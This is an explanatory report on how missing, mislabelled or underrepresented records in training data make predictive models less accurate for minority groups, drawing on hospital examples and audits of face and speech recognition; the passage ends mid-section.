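# Errors and omissions in training data as a cause of inaccurate predictions for minority groups

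## What counts as an error or an omission, and how accuracy is measured for a group

A predictive model is a rule, derived by a computer from records of people whose outcomes are known, for predicting the outcomes of other people. Hospitals use such models to identify patients at risk, lenders to judge who will repay, and courts to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again. Mistakes and gaps in the records can cause wrong predictions. If these mistakes and gaps are concentrated in the records of one racial or social group, the model may be wrong more often about that group.

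### From records to predictions

A record is what a dataset holds about one person. It consists mostly of features, the recorded facts that the model takes as input, such as age or blood pressure. It usually also includes a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and sometimes a group label, the person's recorded race, ethnicity or other group membership.

To fit the model, the computer starts with a rule that has adjustable weights, predicts an outcome for every record and compares each prediction with the label. It gives larger penalties to predictions that are further from the label, and keeps adjusting the weights until the average penalty over all the records stops falling. Developers then test the rule on records they held back from the fitting, and if it does well enough they apply it to new people. These new people may differ from the people in the records. Suresh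 and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call the first group the use population and the second the development population.

The labels are a model's only source of information about the truth during fitting. If they are wrong in some regular way, the model will learn to be wrong in the same way. Fitting also tries to reduce the average penalty across all records, so a group with one record in a hundred accounts for about a hundredth of that average.

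### Five faults in one hospital's data

A hypothetical city hospital has records of 50,000 emergency visits and wants a model that estimates, when a patient arrives, whether they have a bloodstream infection. The features are age, temperature, heart rate, earlier diagnoses and current medicines. The label is the "infection" or "no infection" that a doctor entered at the end of the visit. The group label is the race or ethnicity that a clerk typed in at the front desk. These data can be wrong or missing for a group of patients in five places.

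1. People are absent. Families from one immigrant district go to a free clinic across town, and only a few dozen of the 50,000 visits are theirs. The model has next to nothing from which to learn how infection presents in them.
2. Entries are blank or wrong. A diabetic woman who speaks no English arrives when no interpreter is on duty, and the nurse leaves the field for earlier diagnoses empty. Diabetes raises the risk of infection, but the model scores her as a woman without it.
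3. The label is wrong. The laboratory finds bacteria in a man's blood, the doctor takes them for contamination of the sample, and "no infection" goes into the record.
4. The outcome went unobserved. A doctor sends a feverish patient home without ordering a blood culture, the test that would have settled the matter. The patient either had an infection or did not, and nobody knows which.
5. The group label is wrong. The clerk guesses that a Native American patient is White. If race is not among the features, the prediction stays the same, but when the hospital counts the model's mistakes by race, this patient's missed infection lands in the wrong column.

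Absent people, blank entries and untested patients are omissions, and other faults in the data are errors. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* that developers of medical models often label untested patients negative, assuming that a test would have come back normal. An omission can easily become an error in this way, and later readers of the dataset cannot see it.

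Formal definitions cover only some of these errors and omissions. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) cites an engineering standard under which a health record is incomplete when it lacks a required item that should exist for a patient encounter. The families at the free clinic had no encounter, so by that definition they have no incomplete records. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) divides data quality into completeness, meaning that a field has something in it, and correctness, meaning that its value agrees across datasets. Agreement is a practical but weak test, because two databases that copied the clerk's guess will agree even if the guess was wrong. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were,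 Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that completeness and correctness often vary between racial groups even when all of them are represented in the data.

Distinguishing these faults matters because a fix for one can do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings, used as a proxy for candidates' actual ability, and the new ratings are as biased as the old ones.

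In their notation, X and Y are the true features and outcomes of everyone in the population. A sampling function s selects the people who enter the dataset, and the functions r and t turn their true features and outcomes into the recorded ones. Collecting more people therefore changes only s, and any fault in r or t also affects the new records. Absent families are a failure of s, the blank diabetes field a failure of r, and the doctor's mistaken "no infection" a failure of t. Untested patients can be a failure of t or of s, depending on what the developer does with them. Marking them negative puts errors in the labels, while dropping them leaves a sample made up only of people whom a doctor thought worth testing. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the second situation in courts and banks, where models typically learn only from defendants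 whom a judge released and applicants who received a loan.

### Measuring accuracy group by group

Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital picks a threshold above which it acts. The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of people for whom the resulting yes or no matches the outcome. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 people, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, and the model is right about 950 of them. That is 95% accuracy. But the model may be right about 873 of the 900, which is 97%, and only 77 of the 100, which is 77%:

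0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

The accuracy gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. The minority makes up a tenth of the people but receives 23 of the 50 wrong predictions. If the model were no better than a coin toss for the minority, overall accuracy would still be above 92%.

Suresh and Guttag recount that in the 2010s, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common test set for face analysis software and 4.4% in another. A system could fail on a third of those images and lose only about two percentage points of overall accuracy. By 2019, developers had begun to test on more balanced sets.

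Measuring accuracy separately for each group makes the figures less precise, so a hospital knows least about how well its model works for the smallest groups. An accuracy of 97% measured on 900 people has a margin of error of about one point either way, while an accuracy of 77% measured on 100 people has a margin of about eight. If only ten of those 100 people have an infection, each infection the model misses raises the share of missed infections by ten points.

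Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If 50 people in 1,000 have an infection, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate but misses every infected person. Two other measures separate the kinds of mistake. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses, which in the hospital are infected patients sent home without antibiotics. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, which are healthy patients who get needles and drugs they don't need and spend a night in a bed that someone else needed. Who is harmed depends on what the model flags. In a pretrial court, a false positive is a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble but may be jailed. If a bank's model flags likely defaulters, a false positive is a reliable borrower who is turned away, while a false negative costs the bank money. Even these rates give equal weight to every mistake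 of the same kind, though Mitchell and colleagues observe that being refused a loan for an education is likely to affect a person's life very differently from being refused a similar sum for a vacation home.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. It needs no threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss errors in their level. If the model halved the score of every minority patient, the AUC within the minority would stay the same, but many infected patients would drop below the threshold for treatment. Checking calibration would reveal this error. A model is calibrated for a group if each score matches the share of members with that score who turn out to have the condition, so about 30 in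 100 of those scored 0.3 should have it. Sick members of a group can miss out on care if its scores are too low, and healthy members can face unnecessary treatment or suspicion if the scores are too high.

These measures can give conflicting results even when the records contain no errors or omissions. Suppose a model gives each patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and in both halves of the city, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 and 20% of those who score 0.2 are infected. On the north side, 50 of 100 patients score 0.8, compared with 20 of 100 on the south side, where infection is rarer. The hospital treats the patients who score 0.8.

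| | North side | South side |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an infection | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Calibrated | yes | yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| AUC (ties count half) | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The model misses half the infections on the south side even though none of the records is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that this is unavoidable in general: unless the groups have the condition equally often or the model predicts perfectly, a calibrated score cannot treat both the true cases and the non-cases alike across groups. The same conflict arose in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had a false positive rate twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. The developer answered that defendants rated high risk were rearrested at about the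 same rate whatever their race. Both statements were true. A gap in false negatives or false positives is therefore a reason to check the records, but does not by itself show that they are wrong.

All of these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can mislead when the records are wrong. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tested how much this matters for four risk scores then in use. They took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and matched Black and White people of the same sex and age band with similar arrests. The tools scored the Black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher, a gap small enough to make them look nearly fair. But if the police arrest Black offenders more often for the same conduct, a Black person has probably committed fewer offences than a White person with the same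 arrests. The researchers therefore used national surveys to estimate the chance of arrest for each offence and group, divided arrests by that chance to estimate total offences, and distributed the undetected ones among the people in their sample. Between people matched on this fuller history, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. The size of the change is uncertain, because the added offences are simulated and national arrest rates may not hold in one Texan county.

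### Inaccuracy and injustice

A prediction can be accurate and still describe something unjust. Suppose landlords in one district let damp, crowded flats, infection is common there as a result, and the hospital's model gives the residents high scores. If infections occur as often as the scores predict, the model has made no error, and the injustice is in the housing. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world, and "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that the data accurately reflect. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of the largest American companies. Results in which 5% of the CEOs were women would have been accurate, but checking the data cannot determine whether they would have been acceptable.

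Inaccuracy and unfairness often occur together. Arrest records are inaccurate because they misstate who commits crimes, but Mitchell and colleagues note that even a perfect count of crimes would reflect how a society defines crime. Some information is also left out deliberately, for the sake of fairness. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, although it might well help to predict default. This report is about inaccuracy, meaning predictions that are wrong about people because of what their records get wrong or leave out. More faithful records can in principle correct those predictions, but they would only describe unfair conditions, such as damp flats, in more detail.

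### Why the faults follow social lines

People enter a dataset by dealing with an institution, which some cannot or will not do. In a survey of immigrants in the United States by KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, 15% of immigrant adults had no health insurance, against 6% of adults born in the country, and 29% had skipped or postponed care in the past year, up from 22% in 2023. Most of those who skipped or postponed care gave cost or lack of coverage as the reason. About half of immigrant adults worried that health care providers would pass information to immigration authorities, and 48% of those who were probably undocumented said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of such worries. Credit records also leave people out. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimates that 7.0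 million American adults had no credit record in 2020. Earlier research by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, found that Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others to have no record or one that lenders' software cannot score.

Even a census, which tries to count everyone, misses some groups more than others. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the national total was within a quarter of a percent of the best estimate, but the census undercounted Hispanic people by 5.0% and Native Americans on reservations by 5.6%, and overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.6%. It also overcounted Asian Americans by 2.6%, so minority status alone does not determine whether a group is undercounted or overcounted.

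Other gaps depend on where police patrol and which patients doctors test. People who behave alike may face different odds of arrest depending on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) includes this effect in its model of how arrest data arise. Chang and colleagues compared Black and White emergency patients with the same age, sex, complaint and urgency rating. At a Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of the White patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. The difference is small, and doctors ordered troponin tests, which check for heart damage, more often for Black patients.

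Language barriers can leave gaps in medical records. Müller, Schröder and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in translation?* that ambulance crews attending children in northern Germany noted existing illnesses for half of the German-speaking patients and for 31% of those with whom they had trouble communicating, though the second group had only 45 children. Names can cause gaps that are harder to see. Hospitals and researchers often have to join records from several places by name, date of birth and address, and Barboi and colleagues note that patients whose names depart from Western conventions have more missed and more false matches. A Canadian study, *Describing the linkages of the immigration, refugees and citizenship Canada permanent resident data*, found some of the lowest rates of successful linkage among immigrants from East Asia. Surnames such as Li and Kim are common and short. One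 wrong letter in a name of two or three counts as a large disagreement, so the software may treat one patient's records as belonging to two people. The patient's history is then split between two incomplete records, and if the unmatched record is a death certificate, the hospital's data will show the patient as alive.

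## Groups with too few training examples

The families who use the free clinic account for a few dozen of the hospital's 50,000 visits, though they may be a much larger part of the city it serves. If so, they are underrepresented, meaning that their share of the training data is smaller than their share of the people the hospital will use the model on. Underrepresentation can cause wrong predictions because a small share gives the group little influence over the rule the model learns, and because a small number of records makes whatever the model learns about the group unreliable. A small share usually means few records, but a group that makes up 1% of ten million records still has 100,000 records.

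### How the larger group decides the rule

Suppose the hospital gives up its model in favour of a single blood test, and treats everyone whose result is above a cutoff. The best cutoff for the 900 majority patients in its records is 50. For the 100 minority patients it is 40, because infection raises the result less in them. Suppose also that the cost to each patient is the square of the distance between the hospital's cutoff and the best one for that patient's group. The computer looks for the cutoff c with the lowest total cost:

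900 × (c − 50)² + 100 × (c − 40)²

The cutoff with the smallest total squared error is the average of the two groups' best cutoffs, weighted by the number of patients: (900 × 50 + 100 × 40) / 1,000 = 49. The squared error is then 1 for each majority patient and 81 for each minority patient. With equal numbers from the two groups, the cutoff would be 45 and the squared error would be 25 for every patient.

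More records in the same proportions would not change the cutoff, since 9,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients also give 49. Equal numbers from each group would move it from 49 to 45, which helps the minority but hurts the majority. In a city where nine people in ten belong to the majority, that change raises the average penalty per patient from 9 to 25. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the best shared cutoff would be exactly 50, and the minority's records would have no influence on it.

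How much harm this does depends on how far the groups differ. If 50 were the best cutoff for everyone, the minority would benefit from the majority's 900 records. At the other extreme, a pattern that holds in one group may be reversed in another. The essay *How big data is unfair* (2014) gives the example of a social network that tries to detect fake user names. Many White Americans share the same few names, so an unusual name among them suggests a fake. Real names are far more varied in some ethnic groups, and a rule learned mostly from White Americans will flag them as fake.

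The hospital could try to fix this by using a separate rule for each group, but it would have to know each patient's group and treat patients differently because of it, which may be objectionable in itself. It would also have only 100 records to work out the minority's rule from.

### Why small samples give unstable estimates

Suppose 5% of the patients in every group have an infection, and a hospital estimates this rate from a random sample of each group. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) for a sample of n patients, so halving it requires four times as many patients. It is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 patients and 1.1 points with 400. The estimate from the larger sample will usually fall between 4.6% and 5.4%, while the estimate from the smaller one could easily be 3% or 7%.

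A predictive model has to estimate how the risk of infection changes with age, temperature, earlier diagnoses and combinations of these, and each subdivision leaves fewer patients to learn from. If a tenth of the group's 400 patients have diabetes, the model has 40 diabetic patients to learn from, and about two of them have an infection. One unusual case can change the predictions for every diabetic member of the group. These errors have no consistent direction, so a model fitted to one year's records may overestimate the group's risk and a model fitted to the next year's may underestimate it.

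### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) describes both problems with one formula. Suppose the hospital could collect its training data many times and fit a new model each time. Each patient would then have three predictions to compare: the best possible prediction from the recorded features, the typical prediction (the average over all the models or, for a yes-or-no prediction, their majority vote), and the prediction of one model.

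Noise, N, is the cost of the best possible prediction when compared with what actually happens to patients. Bias, B, is the cost of the typical prediction when compared with the best possible one. Variance, V, is the average cost of the particular models' predictions when compared with the typical one. Averaged over the members of a group, the three add up to the group's error, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is the sum of the differences:

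error = N + B + V

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Bias is a technical term here and does not mean prejudice. For squared loss, the terms add up, but for yes-or-no predictions some of them need weights. For example, if the typical prediction for some patients differs from the best possible one, an unstable model will sometimes be right by luck, so variance reduces the error for those patients. Differences between groups in these terms can also cancel out, so two groups may have equal error for different reasons.

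In the blood test example, the minority's cost of 81 is due to bias, because a single cutoff is too rigid to suit both groups. The example of the 40 diabetic patients illustrates variance. Collecting more records in the same proportions, with the same features, and fitting the same kind of rule reduces only the variance, because noise depends on which features the hospital records and bias depends on the kind of rule. However, a larger dataset allows developers to use a more flexible rule, which can reduce bias. Adding records from the minority alone also moves a shared cutoff towards the minority's best value.

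The way to address unequal noise between groups is to collect new features. Suppose many patients in one group take a medicine that suppresses fever, and the hospital does not record it. Temperature is a poorer guide to infection in that group, so even the best rule will make more mistakes there. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap in errors without further information only by accepting more bias or variance than the best possible model has. In practice, this usually means making worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict. Recording the medicine could instead improve predictions for the first group without making them worse for the other.

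Telling the three terms apart is difficult in practice. Developers can estimate variance by fitting the model again and again to random parts of the data. Noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible model, which nobody has, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often cannot estimate them directly for this reason. Chen and colleagues approach the problem through learning curves, which plot a group's error against the number of training records n, and which usually follow the form

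error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows. If β is 0.5, four times as many records will halve it. The last term, δ, is a floor made up of the noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data. If two groups have different floors, no amount of the same kind of data will close the gap between them. Finding the floor means extrapolating far beyond the available records, and a simulation in the supplement to *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* shows how hard this is to do accurately.

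### Income, hospital deaths and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to three datasets. One held American census data on 32,561 people, a third of them women. They fitted a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, and wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the lower-earning women and 11.1% of the lower-earning men. Its overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, the larger group, with a margin of error of 6.9 points.

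Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. But the learning curves implied that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 in false positives, and the false positive gap was already about that size. One method estimated noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so part of the gap probably comes from the features. The false negative gap was largest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

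One model predicted hospital deaths from clinical notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Neither a group's size nor its death rate was a good guide to how accurate the model was for that group. White patients made up 71% of the total, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%, and least accurate for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", who made up about 15%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them were very different.

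Errors fell for every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. Among cancer patients, however, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those classed as "Other", and more records seemed unlikely to reduce it. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories for these patients instead.

The study's best case for collecting more examples is its book review data, which it used to predict a reader's rating, from 1 to 5, from the text of the review. Of 13,244 reviews on the website Goodreads, 18% were of books by women. The average squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The estimates of the lowest achievable error were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that bias and variance caused the gap. The researchers then kept 1,939 reviews of books by men in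 the training set and increased the number of reviews of books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

The estimated floors are hard to believe. A squared error of 0.001 would mean that a model trained on enough reviews could predict almost exactly how many stars each reader gave, but readers who write similar reviews often give different ratings. The experiment with added reviews is better evidence because it did not depend on extrapolation.

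### Audits of face analysis and face recognition

Chen and colleagues could change the training data and observe the effect, whereas researchers who test commercial software from outside can usually only measure its errors and have to infer the cause.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of this kind. The common test sets contained so few dark-skinned women that the pair built a more balanced one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the members' skin types. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru used the photographs to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from their face.

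| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Having too few of them in the training data would explain this, but the companies did not disclose what data they had used. Poor exposure may also explain it, because manufacturers often set cameras to expose lighter skin well, and a badly exposed photograph contains less information about the face. The low error rate of Face++ for darker-skinned men does not rule this out, because all three programs may have tended to answer "male" when the image was unclear. They were right more often when they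 answered "female" than when they answered "male", which suggests such a tendency.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the photographs from the African parliaments were worse than the European ones. The South African pictures were about as sharp as the European ones, had consistent lighting and showed people with a wide range of skin types. On the South African pictures alone, the programs still misclassified between 24% and 36% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore cannot explain the gap, though a camera could still have exposed darker faces less well than lighter ones in the same room.

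Police forces and border agencies mostly use software for a different task, face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. It can miss a true match or report a false one. In 2019, the American standards institute NIST announced that most of the face recognition programs it had studied performed differently across demographic groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on image quality, including the under-exposure of dark skin, while differences in false matches between groups appear even with good photographs and can result from underrepresentation in the training data. In the 2019 study, programs developed in the United States gave more false matches for Asian faces than for White ones, while programs developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial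 biometrics*. This fits the training-data explanation, since the developers in Asia probably trained on more Asian faces, but their programs may also have differed in other ways.

In recent British tests, results varied widely between programs and settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that British police used to search their national database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people. It measured how often a search for someone not in the database returned a match above a chosen similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches,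 but a gap in missed matches appeared, with the software finding the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. False matches put people in the database at risk, since they may become suspects because they resemble someone else.

The National Physical Laboratory ran the same photographs through the program intended for the Home Office's new face-matching service. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) records no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. When the testers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false match, the only significant differences were between age groups. At a very strict threshold, missed matches were again more common for Black people, especially Black women. Since the photographs were the same, the camera cannot explain why one program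 had a large racial gap in false matches and the other had none. The cause must be the programs' training data or design. The police were also using an old version of the Cognitec software, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions had reduced the gap (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

These were mostly clear photographs of cooperative volunteers. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past police cameras on busy London streets. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of those on its watchlist. The rate ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It varied slightly more with conditions on the street, from 84% on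 one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. At lower thresholds, false alerts differed significantly between groups.

Despite the best of these results, NIST's results from September 2026 show persistent demographic disparities in one-to-one matching, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. The gaps are shrinking among the newest programs that estimate a person's age from a face, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May. Mistaken matches can lead to wrongful arrests when the police rely on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026.

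### Audits of speech recognition

The word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition accuracy, is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's product was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least, with 45% and 23%. The word error rate exceeded 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the White speakers'. The products tested date from 2020 or earlier, and speech recognition has improved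 a great deal since then.

The researchers went further than most auditors to find the cause. Speech software of that period typically combined a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another, with an acoustic model, which connects sounds to words. Many of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and either model could have handled it poorly. Vocabulary was not the problem, because the software's word list included at least 98% of the words each group used.

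The commercial language models were secret, so Koenecke and colleagues tested public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words under the model, so lower is better. Perplexity was 305 for the dialect phrase "he a pastor", compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Over the full set of recordings, however, it was lower for Black speakers (45) than for White speakers (55), partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. The remaining possible cause was the acoustic models. The researchers found 206 cases in which a Black and a White speaker of the same sex and similar age said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, so the difficulty lay in how the words sounded.

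Koenecke and colleagues call too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data the "likely cause". They had not seen that data, and Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* presents the same explanation as speculation. The test recordings also differed in more than the speakers' race. All the White speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and interviewers in Princeville, North Carolina, had used cassette tape in 2004. Princeville had the highest median error rate, 38%, but tape cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate in Washington, D.C., was 31% with digital recordings. In Rochester, New York, it was 20%, close to the 18% in Sacramento. Across the three eastern places, the error rate was higher where speakers used features of the dialect more often, though Rochester had only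 13 speakers.

Some speech may also be harder for any listener to understand. Human transcribers marked a passage as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' recordings and 11% of the White speakers'. Removing doubtful recordings made almost no difference to the results, so unclear speech can explain little of the gap. Only the five companies could have measured how much of the gap came from the training data, because that required retraining the same software with more Black speakers and changing nothing else.

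## Blank and mismeasured entries in people's records

Predictions for a group can be poor even when it has plenty of records, if entries in those records are missing or wrong. For example, a diabetic woman who arrives at a clinic when no interpreter is on duty may end up with an incomplete or inaccurate record. How much harm a missing entry does depends on why it is missing and what the developer puts in its place. A wrong value can be harder to deal with than a missing one, because nothing in the record marks it as doubtful.

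### Three kinds of missing entry

Statisticians classify missing entries by what the chance of a blank depends on. An entry is missing completely at random if that chance is the same for everyone. Suppose a porter drops a tray of blood samples, and twenty patients' records end up without a result for lactate, a sign of oxygen shortage in the tissues that doctors measure in severe infections. The patients whose results were recorded are still a fair sample of all patients, so the hospital loses only some precision.

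The second kind is confusingly called "missing at random". The chance of a blank depends only on facts that the hospital did record. Suppose doctors test lactate in nearly all patients over 65 and in half of the younger ones, choosing among the younger ones without regard to how ill they are. The tested patients tend to be older, so their average result may not represent all the hospital's patients. But within each age band the tested and untested patients are alike, so the hospital can estimate the missing values from tested patients of the same age.

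An entry is missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on the missing value, even among patients whose records otherwise look the same. For example, heavy drinkers may skip a question about alcohol because the answer embarrasses them. The people who did answer drink less on average, so an estimate of average alcohol use based on their answers will be too low.

The same blank can change category when the hospital records more. If a doctor skips the lactate test because a patient looks well, the blank depends on how ill the patient is. If she also types "looks well" into the record, and her impression was her only reason, the result is missing at random. If nurses leave the diabetes field empty only because of the patient's language, and the hospital records language, it can estimate the missing values from other patients who speak that language. If the hospital doesn't record language,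 and diabetes is more common among the patients with empty fields, the estimate will be too low. The hospital cannot tell from the recorded data which case applies, because the evidence is in the missing values. It would have to collect some of them, for instance by calling a random sample of those patients with an interpreter.

### Filling a blank with a normal value

Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, cite a 2017 review of 107 risk prediction tools built on electronic health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. Many methods of fitting a model need a value in every field. The paper describes a common way to impute missing values, which is to enter a normal result for any test that nobody ordered, much as some developers label untested patients negative.

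Suppose lactate averages 4.0 units in patients with a severe infection and 1.2 in everyone else. The result is blank for 10% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients, whether they are sick or not, and the developer fills every blank with 1.2. The healthy patients' average stays the same, but the sick patients' average falls:

majority: 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 3.7

minority: 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 2.9

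The two groups are equally ill, but the sick minority patients now appear much healthier. Filling the blanks with the hospital's average lactate would hardly help, because most patients are well. If 5% have a severe infection, the average is 1.3. A model that relied on lactate alone would miss at least 40% of the sick minority patients and 10% of the sick majority patients.

### Lactate tests in intensive care

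Those percentages are invented, and blanks are not always so uneven. Pradhan and colleagues looked for racial differences in lactate testing among 15,601 adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients were in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and the source of the infection.

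Black patients were slightly more likely than White patients to have a lactate test on the first day. Their odds of having one (the probability of being tested divided by the probability of not being tested) were 1.19 times those of White patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.34. Asian and Hispanic patients and those with limited English did not differ clearly from the comparison groups. Over the whole stay, the number of tests per day did not vary significantly by race or language, but women had 6% fewer tests per day than men.

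This result is reassuring, but intensive care is a favourable setting because staff watch patients closely and lactate is often included in a bundle of blood tests, so no doctor has to choose it. The adjustment also matters, because patients with a planned admission had 70% more lactate tests per day than comparable patients without one, and 20% of White patients had a planned admission, compared with 11% of the others. Doctors may therefore treat similar patients alike while the raw records that a model learns from still hold more lactate results for White patients.

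### Histories lost when records are joined

Some blanks appear only when a hospital joins its records to those of other clinics, which requires matching patients' names. Short surnames such as Li and Kim can cause errors, and *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, lists several other causes. Software may handle surnames with several parts inconsistently, which makes matching less reliable for Hispanic patients. Women who change their name on marriage may have records under both names. A list of nicknames drawn up for one population may be of little use for another, so the software might match Bill to William but not Pepe to José. A program that rejects special characters may discard the record of a patient named Muñoz.

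When software fails to match a patient's records, the joined data doesn't show the failure. If one clinic files Ana García López under García and another under López, the hospital may find no earlier diagnoses for her, just as it would for a woman who had always been healthy. If the software fails to find the histories of 3% of one group and 15% of another, the same percentages of diabetic patients whose diagnosis is recorded elsewhere will appear not to have diabetes. A false match can add someone else's illness to a healthy patient's record. Developers also have difficulty working out why histories are missing, because the cause is in the patients' names, which hospitals usually remove from the data to protect privacy.

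### How random error weakens a feature

A recorded value can be wrong in a random way, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Suppose each blood pressure reading is the true pressure plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true pressure or to the patient's health. If the risk of a stroke rises by β for each unit of true pressure, a straight line fitted to the readings will have a flatter slope:

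fitted slope = β × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

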